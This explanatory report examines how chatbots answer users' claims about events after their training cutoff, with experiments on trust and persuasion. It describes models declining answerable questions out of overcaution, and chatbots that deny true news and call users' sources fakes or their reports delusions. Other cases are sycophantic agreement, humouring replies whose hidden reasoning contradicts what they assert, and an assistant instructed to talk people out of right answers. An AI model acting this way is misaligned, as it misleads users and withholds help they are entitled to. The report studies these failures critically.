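The last two columns of the table matter more for users' claims, because users may mention events too recent for any update to cover, such as a resignation last week. Llama and Gemma became better at declining unanswerable questions while also learning new facts, which shows that a model can do both. But Olmo became 11 percentage points worse, so a developer can't assume the method will work the same way on every model.

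The rest of the training data also affects how often a model declines questions it can't answer. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama on the invented events alone, it correctly declined 69% of the unanswerable questions, down from 81% before training, even though 40% of the event pairs taught it to decline. Adding an equal amount of general preference data unrelated to the events raised the figure to 83%. A developer who trains a model on recent news and tests only whether it has learned the news could therefore miss that it has become more likely to make up answers.

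Models can also be too cautious. With several older methods, which look up facts in a structured database and pass them to the model, models answered only 17% of the questions correctly because they declined to answer 73% of them. In many cases the lookup had failed to find the right fact, so declining was reasonable. But the researchers report that the models also declined when they had the relevant facts. Even with the best prompting methods, models declined to answer 44% of the questions about consequences, although they had the basic facts.

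A model can therefore accept a user's report that Voss has resigned and still refuse to discuss the consequences. A cautious model can even leave out facts it could have given correctly, as GPT-6 Astra did in the tests on financial questions.

When Shapira and colleagues used prompts to make models defer less to users, the models also followed reliable sources less. Similarly, training a model to decline questions about recent events might make it less likely to use correct search results about them.

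Training examples could teach the difference directly. In some, a user would report an event from after the cutoff without evidence, and the preferred answer would be that the model can't tell whether it happened. In others, the same report would come with a search result, and the preferred answer would use it. Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini gives some reason for optimism, since replacing the answers to a few hundred prompts about dates was enough to stop a model from disbelieving the current year. The pairs in SYNAPSE teach a similar distinction for facts in a model's weights, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether the distinction carries over to facts users report.

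## Denial, evasion, condescension and humouring in the reply

When a model can't confirm what a user reports, its developer's rules still allow it to word the reply in many ways. The wording affects what the user learns and whether they can correct a mistake.

### Six replies to one question

Suppose a user on 6 January 2026 asks a model whose training text ends in September 2024, "Now that the US has captured Maduro, who is running Venezuela?" The premise is true. Garcia Cano and Toropin had reported the capture three days earlier, and the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, had just taken office as interim president. Here are six invented replies.

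| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flat denial | "US forces have not captured Nicolás Maduro. He is still the president of Venezuela." |
| Evasive | "Venezuelan politics is complex and changes quickly. For the latest developments, please consult a trusted news source." |
| Condescending | "I understand that this feels real to you, but it didn't happen. Dramatic posts can fool anyone, so it may help to step back and check your sources." |
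| Humouring | "With Maduro gone, the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, takes over his duties." (The model's hidden reasoning calls the capture fictional.) |
| Uncritical agreement | "Yes, US forces captured him, and the opposition now runs the country." |
| Plain | "Maduro was president in September 2024, when my information ends, but that may have changed. I can't search from here. If the US has captured him, his duties pass to the vice-president, who was then Delcy Rodríguez." |

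The next table compares them.

| Reply | What it asserts about the world | What it implies about the user | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | Maduro is in office | They are wrong | Argue or look elsewhere |
| Evasive | Almost nothing | Their claim is doubtful, or too delicate to discuss | Look elsewhere, without knowing whether the chatbot could have checked |
| Condescending | The capture didn't happen and the reports are false | They are gullible or confused | Defend their judgment, or start to doubt true reports |
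| Humouring | The capture happened | Openly, nothing; in the hidden reasoning, that they are making it up | Use the answer, unaware that the model treats it as fiction |
| Uncritical agreement | The capture happened and the opposition took over | They are a reliable source | Use the answer, including the part the model made up |
| Plain | Maduro was president in September 2024, and the model can't tell what happened later | They may know something newer | Check the news, or use the conditional answer |

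A user with a newspaper open can easily catch a flat denial. An evasive reply contains no factual errors, so an audit that counts errors would pass it, even though it doesn't help the user.

The agreeing reply starts with a true statement, then adds a plausible but false account of what happened next. The Trump administration chose to work with Rodríguez instead of the opposition, which surprised many Venezuelans. The model had only the user's word for the capture and no information about what followed, and it would have agreed just as readily if the user had misread a headline.

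The plain reply is the longest, mostly because the model in the example can't search the web. If it could, it could look up the news and simply answer that Rodríguez is now interim president.

### "Admit that you were wrong"

Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave a notorious, condescending reply in February 2023, about a week after its announcement. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots of the conversation, which began when a user asked where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water* in Blackpool. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date, 16 December 2022, was in the future. It then correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023, but said this was before 16 December 2022.

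Soon afterwards the chatbot wrote that it was "very confident" the year was 2022. When the user cited the calendar on their phone, it suggested that the phone was faulty or that the user had changed the date by accident. It also suggested that the user might be joking and complained that they were wasting its time. Finally, it told the user to admit the error and apologise, to stop arguing, or to start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

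Microsoft responded that the product was a preview and that it expected mistakes. The screenshots come from one early conversation, but they show how a mistake about a date can turn into accusations. If the year was 2022, both the phone and the user had to be wrong. A chatbot that sticks to a false statement has to explain away the evidence against it, often by attributing some fault to the person who presented it.

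### Explaining away the news

Perplexity's answer to WIRED's question about Maduro was more polite, but it also explained away the evidence. It stated that no such invasion had taken place and that credible reporting didn't support the question's premise. If the user was seeing sensational claims, it added, "they likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". According to Marcus, ChatGPT similarly attributed "confusion" about the capture to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation".

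In Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center argues that confident errors like Perplexity's may persuade users that someone has manipulated them, and so add to the confusion in an already muddled information environment. A flat denial gives a user who accepts it one false belief about Venezuela, but Perplexity's explanation may also make the user stop trusting the news outlet that correctly reported the capture. The risk is greatest for people who use chatbots to check what they have read.

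The Tow Center didn't test this, and the effect probably depends on where the user saw the news. A user who had read about the capture in three newspapers would probably conclude that the chatbot was wrong, while one who had seen only a stranger's post would have more reason to believe the chatbot.

The Tow Center is too generous when it also allows that Perplexity's answer was "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". The answer opened by denying an invasion without giving a date, and the Associated Press had already reported both the attack and the capture. The date would have helped if it had come first, as in "Maduro was president in late 2025, and I have no later information."

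### One user's argument with ChatGPT

The blog Howling Infinite published a long argument with ChatGPT from April 2026, which began when the chatbot said that Maduro was still in power. This single user's account doesn't establish which model answered or whether search was on, and it can't show how common such arguments are.

The blogger first listed outlets that had reported the capture, including CNN, Al Jazeera and NPR. ChatGPT suggested that a search tool had listed articles that didn't exist, or that the pages were fakes, and asked for the text of a real one. The blogger pasted in a BBC report. ChatGPT wrote that it read like a "fabricated or corrupted article", citing missing spaces in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", flaws that copying from a web page tends to leave.

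An Associated Press report also failed to convince ChatGPT, which wrote that the more authentic the report looked, the more revealing its flaws were. The blogger then pasted in Donald Trump's entire State of the Union address, which mentions the raid. ChatGPT replied that the style of the address drifted into parody and that all the material together was probably a sophisticated fabrication.

A reply can be condescending without being rude. ChatGPT's tone was mostly courteous, and at one point it wrote "This isn't you being careless", but it was still telling a blogger who had read the news correctly that they had fallen for an elaborate fake.

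The model's main argument was that the capture of a president would have received extensive coverage worldwide, and that no such coverage existed. For events after the training cutoff, a lack of known coverage is not evidence unless the model has searched for it. The argument also seems stronger for bigger events, so a model that relies on it will be most confident when it denies the biggest news.

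Partway through, ChatGPT conceded that it should have said that it wasn't aware of the event and that recent news would need checking, but in the same message it repeated that there was "no credible evidence" of the capture. On 22 May the blogger asked about a similar case, in which ChatGPT had wrongly denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. This time it proposed a better reply, beginning "I may be relying on outdated information."

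A chatbot that admits an error may later repeat it. The blog reprints a post by Abe Gurko, who had also argued with ChatGPT about Mamdani and eventually got it to concede. When Gurko showed it an article about the argument, ChatGPT again called the statement that Mamdani was mayor "factually incorrect" and advised against publishing. Correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't change its weights, so the user may have to correct it again.

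### Why humouring is dishonest

A humouring reply can be entirely accurate. In the example, Rodríguez did take over Maduro's duties. But the reply presents the capture as fact while the model's hidden reasoning treats it as fiction, as Gemini 3's reasoning did with real news. This gives the user a false impression of how the model reached its answer.

This can cause trouble later in the conversation, for example if the user next asks whether to cancel a flight to Caracas on Friday. The model might carry on with what it takes to be a story, or it might answer from its outdated training data, in which no attack has happened, and advise the user to go. The user would have no warning, because the earlier reply hid the disagreement. Had the model flatly denied the attack, the user could at least have pasted in a news report or switched on search.

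The system has produced two incompatible descriptions of the same event and shown the user only one, which the user will reasonably take as the basis for the answer. This is a problem whether or not language models have beliefs, so it isn't answered by the objection that a model has no beliefs to hide.

Going along with an invented premise isn't always dishonest. If a user asks for help with a thriller about the capture of a president, the user knows that the model is treating the capture as fiction. The model could be equally open about real news by stating its doubt or asking whether the user means a real event.

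An openly conditional answer is usually more useful. For example, the model could write, "If the US has captured Maduro, the vice-president takes over his duties for up to 90 days." This gives much the same information as the humouring reply, but the "if" means that the model doesn't assert that the capture happened. The user, who knows that it did, can draw the conclusion, and a user who was mistaken could see that the model hadn't confirmed it.

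Conditional answers still depend on old knowledge. The 90-day rule comes from Venezuela's constitution, which also lets the national assembly extend the period by another 90 days. According to the Associated Press report the blogger pasted, Rodríguez was still acting president in April after her first 90 days ran out, although lawmakers had held no public vote on an extension. A model that gives the rule should therefore add that events may not have followed it.

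The word "if" can also sound like doubt. Someone who mentions that their own town's mayor has resigned may not want a conditional reply to a fact they know first-hand. The model could instead help with the question and mention briefly that it is relying on the user for the news. This is still transparent, because the user knows where the premise came from.

### When true news sounds like a delusion

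Condescension can be especially harmful when a model treats what a user says as a symptom of mental illness, as when it mistakes the news that American forces have flown Maduro to New York for a delusion.

Clinicians sometimes misdiagnose a patient's accurate account as a delusion, often because they couldn't or didn't check it. This is called the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general, whose true allegations about the Watergate scandal many people dismissed. A chatbot without search can't check a user's account either, and it also lacks the clinician's knowledge of the past year's news.

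A standard definition of delusions can make the error worse. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) defines them as fixed beliefs that don't change even with conflicting evidence. A user who knows that Maduro is in New York will keep saying so however often the model denies it. If the model counts its own denials as conflicting evidence, the user's persistence will look like a symptom of delusion.

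*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how safely models respond as counsellors, calls treating normal emotional responses as clinical "overpathologizing". In a milder form, the counsellor speculates about a personality disorder. In the most severe form, it recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on limited evidence. The test concerns emotions rather than news, but advising a user to see a psychiatrist because they reported a real military raid would be a similar mistake.

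Anthropic tells Claude Fable 5.1 that reasonable disagreements are not detachment from reality, and forbids it to name a diagnosis that the person hasn't disclosed. The model may still suggest talking to a professional if it notices signs of psychosis. So it could respond to news of Maduro's capture by suggesting a doctor without breaking the rule on diagnosis, and the user would probably find that as insulting as a diagnosis.

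### The danger of agreeing with real delusions

Anthropic has good reason to keep a rule about psychosis, because chatbots have also encouraged real delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations and found that the chatbots were highly sycophantic, which may make them dangerous for people prone to delusions. Every user in the study talked to a chatbot that misrepresented its sentience or its abilities. The sample wasn't representative, so the study doesn't show how common such conversations are.

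According to Slashdot, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 on 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that people had shared online. Its reporters reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional characteristics. The same week, Anthropic announced new base instructions for Claude, telling it to point out factual errors. This could help a user who wrongly thinks they have discovered a new law of physics, but a model with old training data could mistake accurate news for factual errors.

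Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* that some models reacted too early and others never reacted. They wrote 30 messages from an invented user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually developed psychotic ideas, some about the AI itself. In November and December 2025, they sent one message a day to each of 15 models. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

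Claude Haiku 4.5 began describing the user's experiences in clinical terms on the third day, and on 28 of the 30 days it advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature because it left little chance to explain the experiences or test them against reality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never adopted a clinical view and offered more emotional support as the user got worse. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently recognised the problem from day 21 but never suggested a break from the chatbot.

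The experiment didn't include a healthy user with surprising but true news, so it can't show how often a model would mistake such news for a symptom. In such a test, a model that advised everyone to see a doctor would appear to recognise psychosis very quickly. Each model also had only one conversation, in which the user's messages followed a fixed script regardless of what the model wrote.

More recent models also differ considerably in how they score on *DelusionEval*'s (2026) measure of endorsing delusions, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32.1 and Grok 4.20 at 62.3. Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York, who worked on another study of chatbots and delusions, told 404 Media that recent progress shows safer behaviour is technically feasible.

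Wording meant to be kind can go wrong whether the user is right or wrong. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an evaluator noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's inaccurate claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A deluded user may remember only the validation. If the user is right, an opening such as "I understand that this feels real to you" is patronising.

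Long conversations may increase the tension. Fitzgerald complains in *The Long Conversation Problem* that a reminder Anthropic adds to long conversations can turn Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic. This is one writer's opinion, but a user trying to convince a chatbot of true news is quite likely to end up in a long conversation.

A model can reduce both risks by first considering what kind of claim the user has made. It may not know about a public event because of its knowledge cutoff, and a search will usually settle whether the event happened. But the cutoff gives it no reason to take seriously the idea that a chatbot is sending someone secret messages, and a news search couldn't settle that claim.

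Some messages combine a true claim about the news with an unfounded one. A user might write that a warning they sent through the chatbot led the US to capture Maduro. A model with search could confirm the capture, say it has no reason to think the user caused it, and gently suggest that the user talk to someone they trust. If it also denied the capture, the user would know it was wrong about that and would have less reason to listen to the rest.

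## What experiments show about these replies and users' trust

When a chatbot wrongly denies a recent event that a user mentions, the user may stop listening to it if they notice the error, or believe it if they don't. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have instead studied chatbots that argue with people, talk down to them, agree with them or admit mistakes, mostly on subjects other than news. This evidence is indirect, and how far it applies depends a lot on whether the participants could tell that the chatbot was wrong.

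The closest observation comes from *Sword and Shield* (2025), which studied how people use language models to deal with disinformation. Its chatbot was trained largely on text generated by GPT-4, whose earliest reported cutoff is September 2021. Participants noticed outdated or incorrect answers, which reduced their trust. But the finding combines outdated answers with other mistakes, so it can't show how much harm a false denial does.

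### Trust and reliance

Trust is what users say or feel about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its answers. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, for example by asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that a chatbot's advice "seemed credible". To measure reliance, they can ask a question, let the chatbot argue for an answer, ask the question again and count how many people switch to the chatbot's answer.

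Some people would switch anyway because they were guessing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, allow for this with a simple estimate. If c is a person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1, the chance that they switch without being persuaded is

(1 − c) / 2.

Someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time, and someone who is 95% sure would switch 2.5% of the time.

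A reply that raises users' trust helps them only if the chatbot is reliable. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot that was sometimes wrong to look for information. Those who trusted it more did better when its answer was right but worse when it was wrong. With wrong answers, each extra unit of trust was associated with about 31% lower odds of a correct final answer.

### A chatbot that always disagrees

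Users can trust a chatbot less when it contradicts them, even if it hasn't made a mistake. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students each spent five to ten rounds discussing whether economic growth can help environmental protection with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. One chatbot opposed whatever the student argued, one agreed with it, and one gave an argument for each side. The students then discussed the topic with a person and filled in a questionnaire.

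| Chatbot | Students | Trust, out of 7 | Changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 | 59% |
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 27 | 5.17 | 33% |

The students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the other two, yet it changed the most minds. The evidence for lower trust is stronger than the evidence for persuasion, because the difference in opinion change is statistically significant only between the opposing and balanced chatbots. The 59% includes anyone who moved from a clear opinion to "I am not sure", so not all of these students adopted the chatbot's view.

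Students may have lost trust in the opposing chatbot partly because it argued against their current position and so switched sides when they did. One student called it unreliable because it had adopted her opinion after a single question. Three others found it pushy or rigid. A chatbot that insists Maduro is still in office keeps to one position, so users wouldn't call it unreliable for switching sides, but they could easily find it pushy or rigid.

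The students had good reason to be open to persuasion, since the question has no agreed answer and the chatbot's arguments may have been sound. Whether American forces captured Maduro is a question of fact, and a good argument about how newspapers would have covered it shouldn't change the mind of someone who has read the coverage. The result is still relevant to false denials because it shows that people can distrust a chatbot and still be influenced by it. A developer who saw only the trust ratings might wrongly conclude that users were ignoring the opposing chatbot.

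### Talked out of a right answer

The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer to testing a false denial, because their questions had right answers and their chatbot often argued for wrong ones. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10 (the answer is day 9, not day 5). Participants then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot for up to five minutes each. It ran on GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

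In the first experiment, with 123 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation the students saw the correct answer. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, and the assistant always disagreed with them. They adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Chance alone would have produced a rate of about 40%.

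The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The three figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's record made no difference. The students did rate the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors, but this didn't affect their final decisions.

In the first experiment, too, trust and reliance did not match. The students gave the assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and recognised that it was often incorrect, but most still took its advice on the last question. With only two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the students could have chosen the other answer.

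The third experiment is the most relevant to a user who knows what happened. For their last question, the 420 participants returned to the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued that they were wrong. Some participants had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line message giving its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

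| Form of the advice | Participants saw correct answers | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | No | 19% | 16% |

Chance alone would have produced a switching rate of about 3%. Each group had only 39 to 61 people, so any of these percentages could be off by ten points or more. The difference between 38% and 48% may just be sampling error, but the difference between 67% and 21% is much too large for that.

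A flat denial with no explanation resembles the one-line message, while ChatGPT's long argument with the Howling Infinite blogger is closer to the conversation. The 67% is the most worrying figure because it fits an ordinary situation. Someone whose chatbot has given good answers about recipes and spreadsheets for months, and who has checked many of them, has good reason to take the chatbot seriously when it denies a piece of news.

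Real users who know the news would probably be harder to persuade than these participants, though. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, and participants in the first experiment got only 49% of the 30 questions right. Feeling 95% sure was a poor guide to being right, so it made sense to listen to an argument. A user who has read about Maduro's capture in three newspapers has evidence that doesn't depend on their own reasoning. They can also reread the newspapers, while the researchers told participants not to look anything up. And GPT-4.5 was instructed to win the argument, whereas a chatbot with old training data has no such instruction.

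Users who have seen only a headline or a stranger's post are in a weaker position, and they are also the most likely to ask a chatbot whether a story is true. Across the four experiments, people who had the right answer were easier to talk out of it when they were less confident. The researchers' statistical model estimates that 60% of people who were 90% confident would give up the right answer, compared with 82% of those who were 50% confident.

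The fourth experiment compared the assistant with human advisers, who were played by some of the 386 participants. People ended up agreeing with the language model in 83% of conversations and with another person in 65%. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%, so the model's advantage didn't come from its earlier answers. People relied on the model heavily at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A new user who asks about surprising news may therefore defer to the chatbot before seeing whether its answers are reliable.

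Participants were poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, someone had instructed the bad assistant to mislead them, but they rated this explanation about as likely as honest errors (5.9 and 5.7 out of 7). A user who catches a chatbot denying Maduro's capture might as easily suspect censorship as the real cause, which is old training data and a skipped search. Giving the date when the model's information ends at least offers the user the correct explanation.

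### Does condescension reduce trust?

*Mansplainable AI* (Nova, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested a deliberately condescending chatbot on 108 people. Participants typed in three ambiguous sentences, such as "I'm stuffed but I could still eat dessert", and the chatbot rated how positive each one was from 1 to 10 and explained its rating.

Nova created three chatbots by changing the instructions to an OpenAI model. The "mansplaining" chatbot had to explain its rating as if to a five-year-old, show no doubt and use phrases such as "It's quite simple". It often ended with "I hope that breaks it down enough for you." The default chatbot had no instructions about style. The compassionate one had to be warm and use cautious phrases such as "I think" and "It seems like".

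The instructions worked, in that participants found the mansplaining chatbot more patronizing, less respectful and less polite than the other two. They were also more likely to think that it considered them incompetent and inexperienced, and they enjoyed using it less than the compassionate one. But their ratings of its trustworthiness, accuracy, intelligence and helpfulness, and their willingness to recommend it, did not differ significantly from those for the other chatbots.

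So people can resent a chatbot's manner without thinking its answers are worse. If this carries over to news, a condescending denial could upset users and still convince them. The thesis is only weak evidence for that, because each group had just 32 to 36 people after Nova excluded six non-binary participants. Groups of that size reliably reveal only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

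Participants also had no way to catch the chatbot in a mistake, because nobody can prove that a sentence about dessert deserves a 5 rather than a 7. A user who had just read about Maduro's capture would find the chatbot both patronizing and plainly wrong. Each fault probably makes the other more annoying, but the thesis didn't test the combination.

Nova expected gender to matter, since mansplaining usually means a man explaining something to a woman who already knows it. Women did react differently from men in several ways:

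- Women felt less dominant in the conversation (2.7 out of 7, against 3.4 for men).
- They enjoyed the chatbots less (47.7 out of 100, against 60.2).
- They rated the default chatbot as more confident than men did.
- They were more likely to think that the chatbot believed it knew more than they did, to a degree that depended on which chatbot they used.

The first two differences applied to the chatbots in general, so they don't show that condescension affects women more. The other two did depend on the type of chatbot, but Nova tested 36 ratings. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, about two of the 36 would show such a pattern by chance. The thesis gives good evidence that people notice condescension, but little evidence that women and men respond to it differently. It included too few non-binary people to draw conclusions about them.

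A polite opening doesn't seem to make a denial more convincing. Jones and colleagues found that the assistant was less persuasive when it used phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but..." The link disappeared once they accounted for the rest of the conversation, perhaps because the assistant used such phrases mainly with people who were already resisting. An opening like "I understand that this feels real to you" may therefore irritate a user without making the chatbot more persuasive.

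### Agreement with and without compliments

When a chatbot agrees with its users, its tone affects how sincere it seems. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) asked 224 Americans to discuss driverless cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot first described both benefits and risks, then took the participant's side in half the conversations and stayed balanced in the other half. In each half, some participants had a version that praised them, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest had one with a neutral, professional tone.

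Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, answering questions such as whether its messages felt insincere and whether it was pretending to please its users. Scores in the table range from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean that it seemed more authentic.

| Tone | Took the user's side | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot took the user's side, it seemed less authentic if its tone was complimentary and more authentic if its tone was neutral. People who found the chatbot authentic also tended to trust it, and Sun and Wang infer from this that the combination of tone and agreement affects trust. This effect is indirect, and the combination accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how authentic the chatbot seemed.

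Another reason for caution is that participants barely noticed the difference the experiment was meant to test. They rated the complimentary version of the chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for how complimentary it was, and the neutral version 4.81. Their comments are more persuasive than these averages. In the group with both praise and agreement, 26 people were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". In the group with neutral agreement, one participant thought the chatbot agreed because their own arguments were good, not because "it is programmed to do so", although Sun and Wang had programmed it to agree.

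This makes calm agreement riskier than gushing agreement when the subject is news. A user who has misread a headline as announcing a resignation may become suspicious if the reply gushes "You're absolutely right!", but a sober reply that takes the resignation for granted looks like independent confirmation. Of the participants who started with an opinion about driverless cars, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to a neutral-toned chatbot that took their side, compared with 57% for one that stayed balanced. Sun and Wang don't report a significance test for that gap, so it is only suggestive.

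The sign that a humouring reply is insincere is in the model's hidden reasoning, which participants in this experiment did not see. If they had read reasoning that described their opinion as part of a game, they would presumably have given a low score for sincerity, but that is a guess. To users who don't see the reasoning, a neutral humouring reply looks just like honest agreement and should earn the same trust.

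Compliments may work differently when the chatbot disagrees with the user. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, the odds that the assistant persuaded someone who disagreed with it were 55% higher when it flattered them. The link held when the researchers counted only flattery in the assistant's first message, so praise for people who had already given in can't fully explain it. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it didn't simply adopt the user's view. A false denial that begins by praising the user for checking might therefore be more convincing than a blunt one. But neither study compared denials with and without flattery, and the first result is a correlation.

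### Neutral and hedged replies

Some of these experiments included a chatbot that stayed neutral or sounded unsure, and those results are moderately encouraging for developers who want a model to neither confirm nor deny a claim. None included a chatbot that refused to answer or gave only generalities.

In the study by Song and colleagues, the balanced chatbot received the highest trust rating, although it wasn't significantly ahead of the one that agreed. In the study by Sun and Wang, people whose chatbot stayed balanced reported more irritation and resistance than those whose chatbot took their side (an average score of 2.75, against 2.09). These findings are compatible, since people may be annoyed that a chatbot won't back them and still consider it credible.

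But these balanced chatbots gave people many arguments for and against, while an evasive reply, such as advice to consult a trusted news source, gives them nothing to work with. Balance also suits questions of opinion better than questions of fact. Someone who mentions that Maduro is in New York doesn't want an argument on each side. The results therefore support a neutral reply only if it includes something useful, such as the model's most recent information or an answer that begins with "if".

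Nova's thesis comes closest to testing hedging. Its compassionate chatbot wrote that a sentence "could be seen as positive by some people" and that others might read it differently. Participants found this chatbot more considerate than the default one and didn't rate it as significantly less intelligent, confident or accurate. A few cautious words may therefore not make a model look incompetent.

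That chatbot was warm as well as cautious, so the thesis can't separate their effects. Warmth might have made up for some of the harm done by the hedging. The hedges were also vague, which suits an ambiguous sentence. "My information ends in September 2024" is more specific, since the user learns from it which answers to doubt and why. Researchers could usefully test whether people trust a model more when it gives such a reason than when it only says that things may have changed.

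### Admitting the mistake

A chatbot that has made a false denial can still correct itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters who makes a correction. In their study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. Drew then made a false statement about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

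| Source of the correction | Trust in Drew, out of 7 | Drew's expertise, out of 7 | Drop in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by about the same amount, but participants rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it had corrected itself. This advantage of around 0.8 points is fairly large for a study of this kind. Judging from the reported statistics, the researchers analysed data from about 102 of the 120 participants.

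Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs a chatbot's error without damaging its credibility. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because it had no group in which the error went uncorrected and nobody rated the trustworthiness of the chatbot, Drew, before the error. Drew may have lost some trust in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee also note that some people in the self-correction group didn't fully regain their trust. So admitting an error is better for a chatbot's credibility than letting somebody else point it out, but we don't yet know whether it restores that credibility.

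Participants' comments suggest why the correction helped. Several took it as a sign of honesty, and one wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". An ordinary language model doesn't learn from corrections in this way, as Abe Gurko found when ChatGPT repeated a denial it had already conceded was wrong. An apology can therefore earn a model more trust than it deserves. The model would be more honest if it added that it may make the same error in a new conversation unless it searches.

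Drew also brought up its error unprompted, about a fact that many participants had believed. After a false denial, the user usually spots the error and has to argue for it. Sen and Lee tested Drew correcting itself and a web page correcting Drew, but nothing in between, such as a chatbot that gives in after the user has pasted in two news reports. The closest match to their successful case would be a chatbot that denies the capture, searches on its own initiative and then reports that it was wrong. A half-concession like the one ChatGPT made to the Howling Infinite blogger probably wouldn't have the same benefit.

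A chatbot's friendliness could help or hurt. When Drew corrected itself, people who had shared more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but there was no such link when the correction came from elsewhere. A chatbot that falsely denies what a user says is also correcting the user, so the same closeness might make the denial more persuasive. A friendly chatbot may also lose more trust when someone else exposes its error. One participant who heard the truth from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie.

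### Two kinds of user, two dangers

Unlike most participants in these experiments, a user who knows that Maduro was captured can see at once that a denial is wrong. The main danger for this user is losing trust in a system that is still useful. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a false denial is good evidence that the chatbot is unreliable about recent events. But it is hardly any evidence that the chatbot is bad at grammar or long division.

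People don't always limit their distrust to the topic a chatbot got wrong. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a pilot study in which participants carried out computer security tasks with a chatbot that sometimes gave bad advice. One participant thought its password advice was wrong but still trusted it on antivirus software and firewalls. Another, whose trust was "shattered", immediately stopped believing it about anything. The pilot was too small to show which reaction is more common, but both seem plausible after a chatbot wrongly denies a recent event. A chatbot could encourage the narrower reaction by explaining that its error came from old information, since users otherwise have to guess the cause.

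For a user who has only half heard the news, the greater danger is believing the denial. In the pilot, a participant who admitted to not being an expert followed inaccurate antivirus advice and was glad of "a straight answer from the chatbot". Such users also get little feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answers, and someone who believes that the capture never happened has less reason to look for them. Big news will probably reach them anyway within a day or two, but news of a local resignation may not.

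A single trust score can hide both problems. Suppose 1,000 people mention a true event to a chatbot, and it tells all of them that the event didn't happen. Of the 1,000, 700 have read proper reports and 300 have seen only a social media post. If 5% of the first group and half of the second believe the denial, the chatbot misleads 185 people, and the other 815 keep their original view or remain unsure. These rates are invented, but in any such case the misled people have no reason to complain and may well rate the chatbot highly. If the developer then made the denials warmer and more persuasive, the average rating could rise because more people believed them.

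To measure a reply's effects, researchers would have to ask people what they now think happened and how much they trust the chatbot. They could give some participants full news reports and others only a headline, show each participant one of the possible replies, and later check whether participants still use the chatbot for questions it can answer well.
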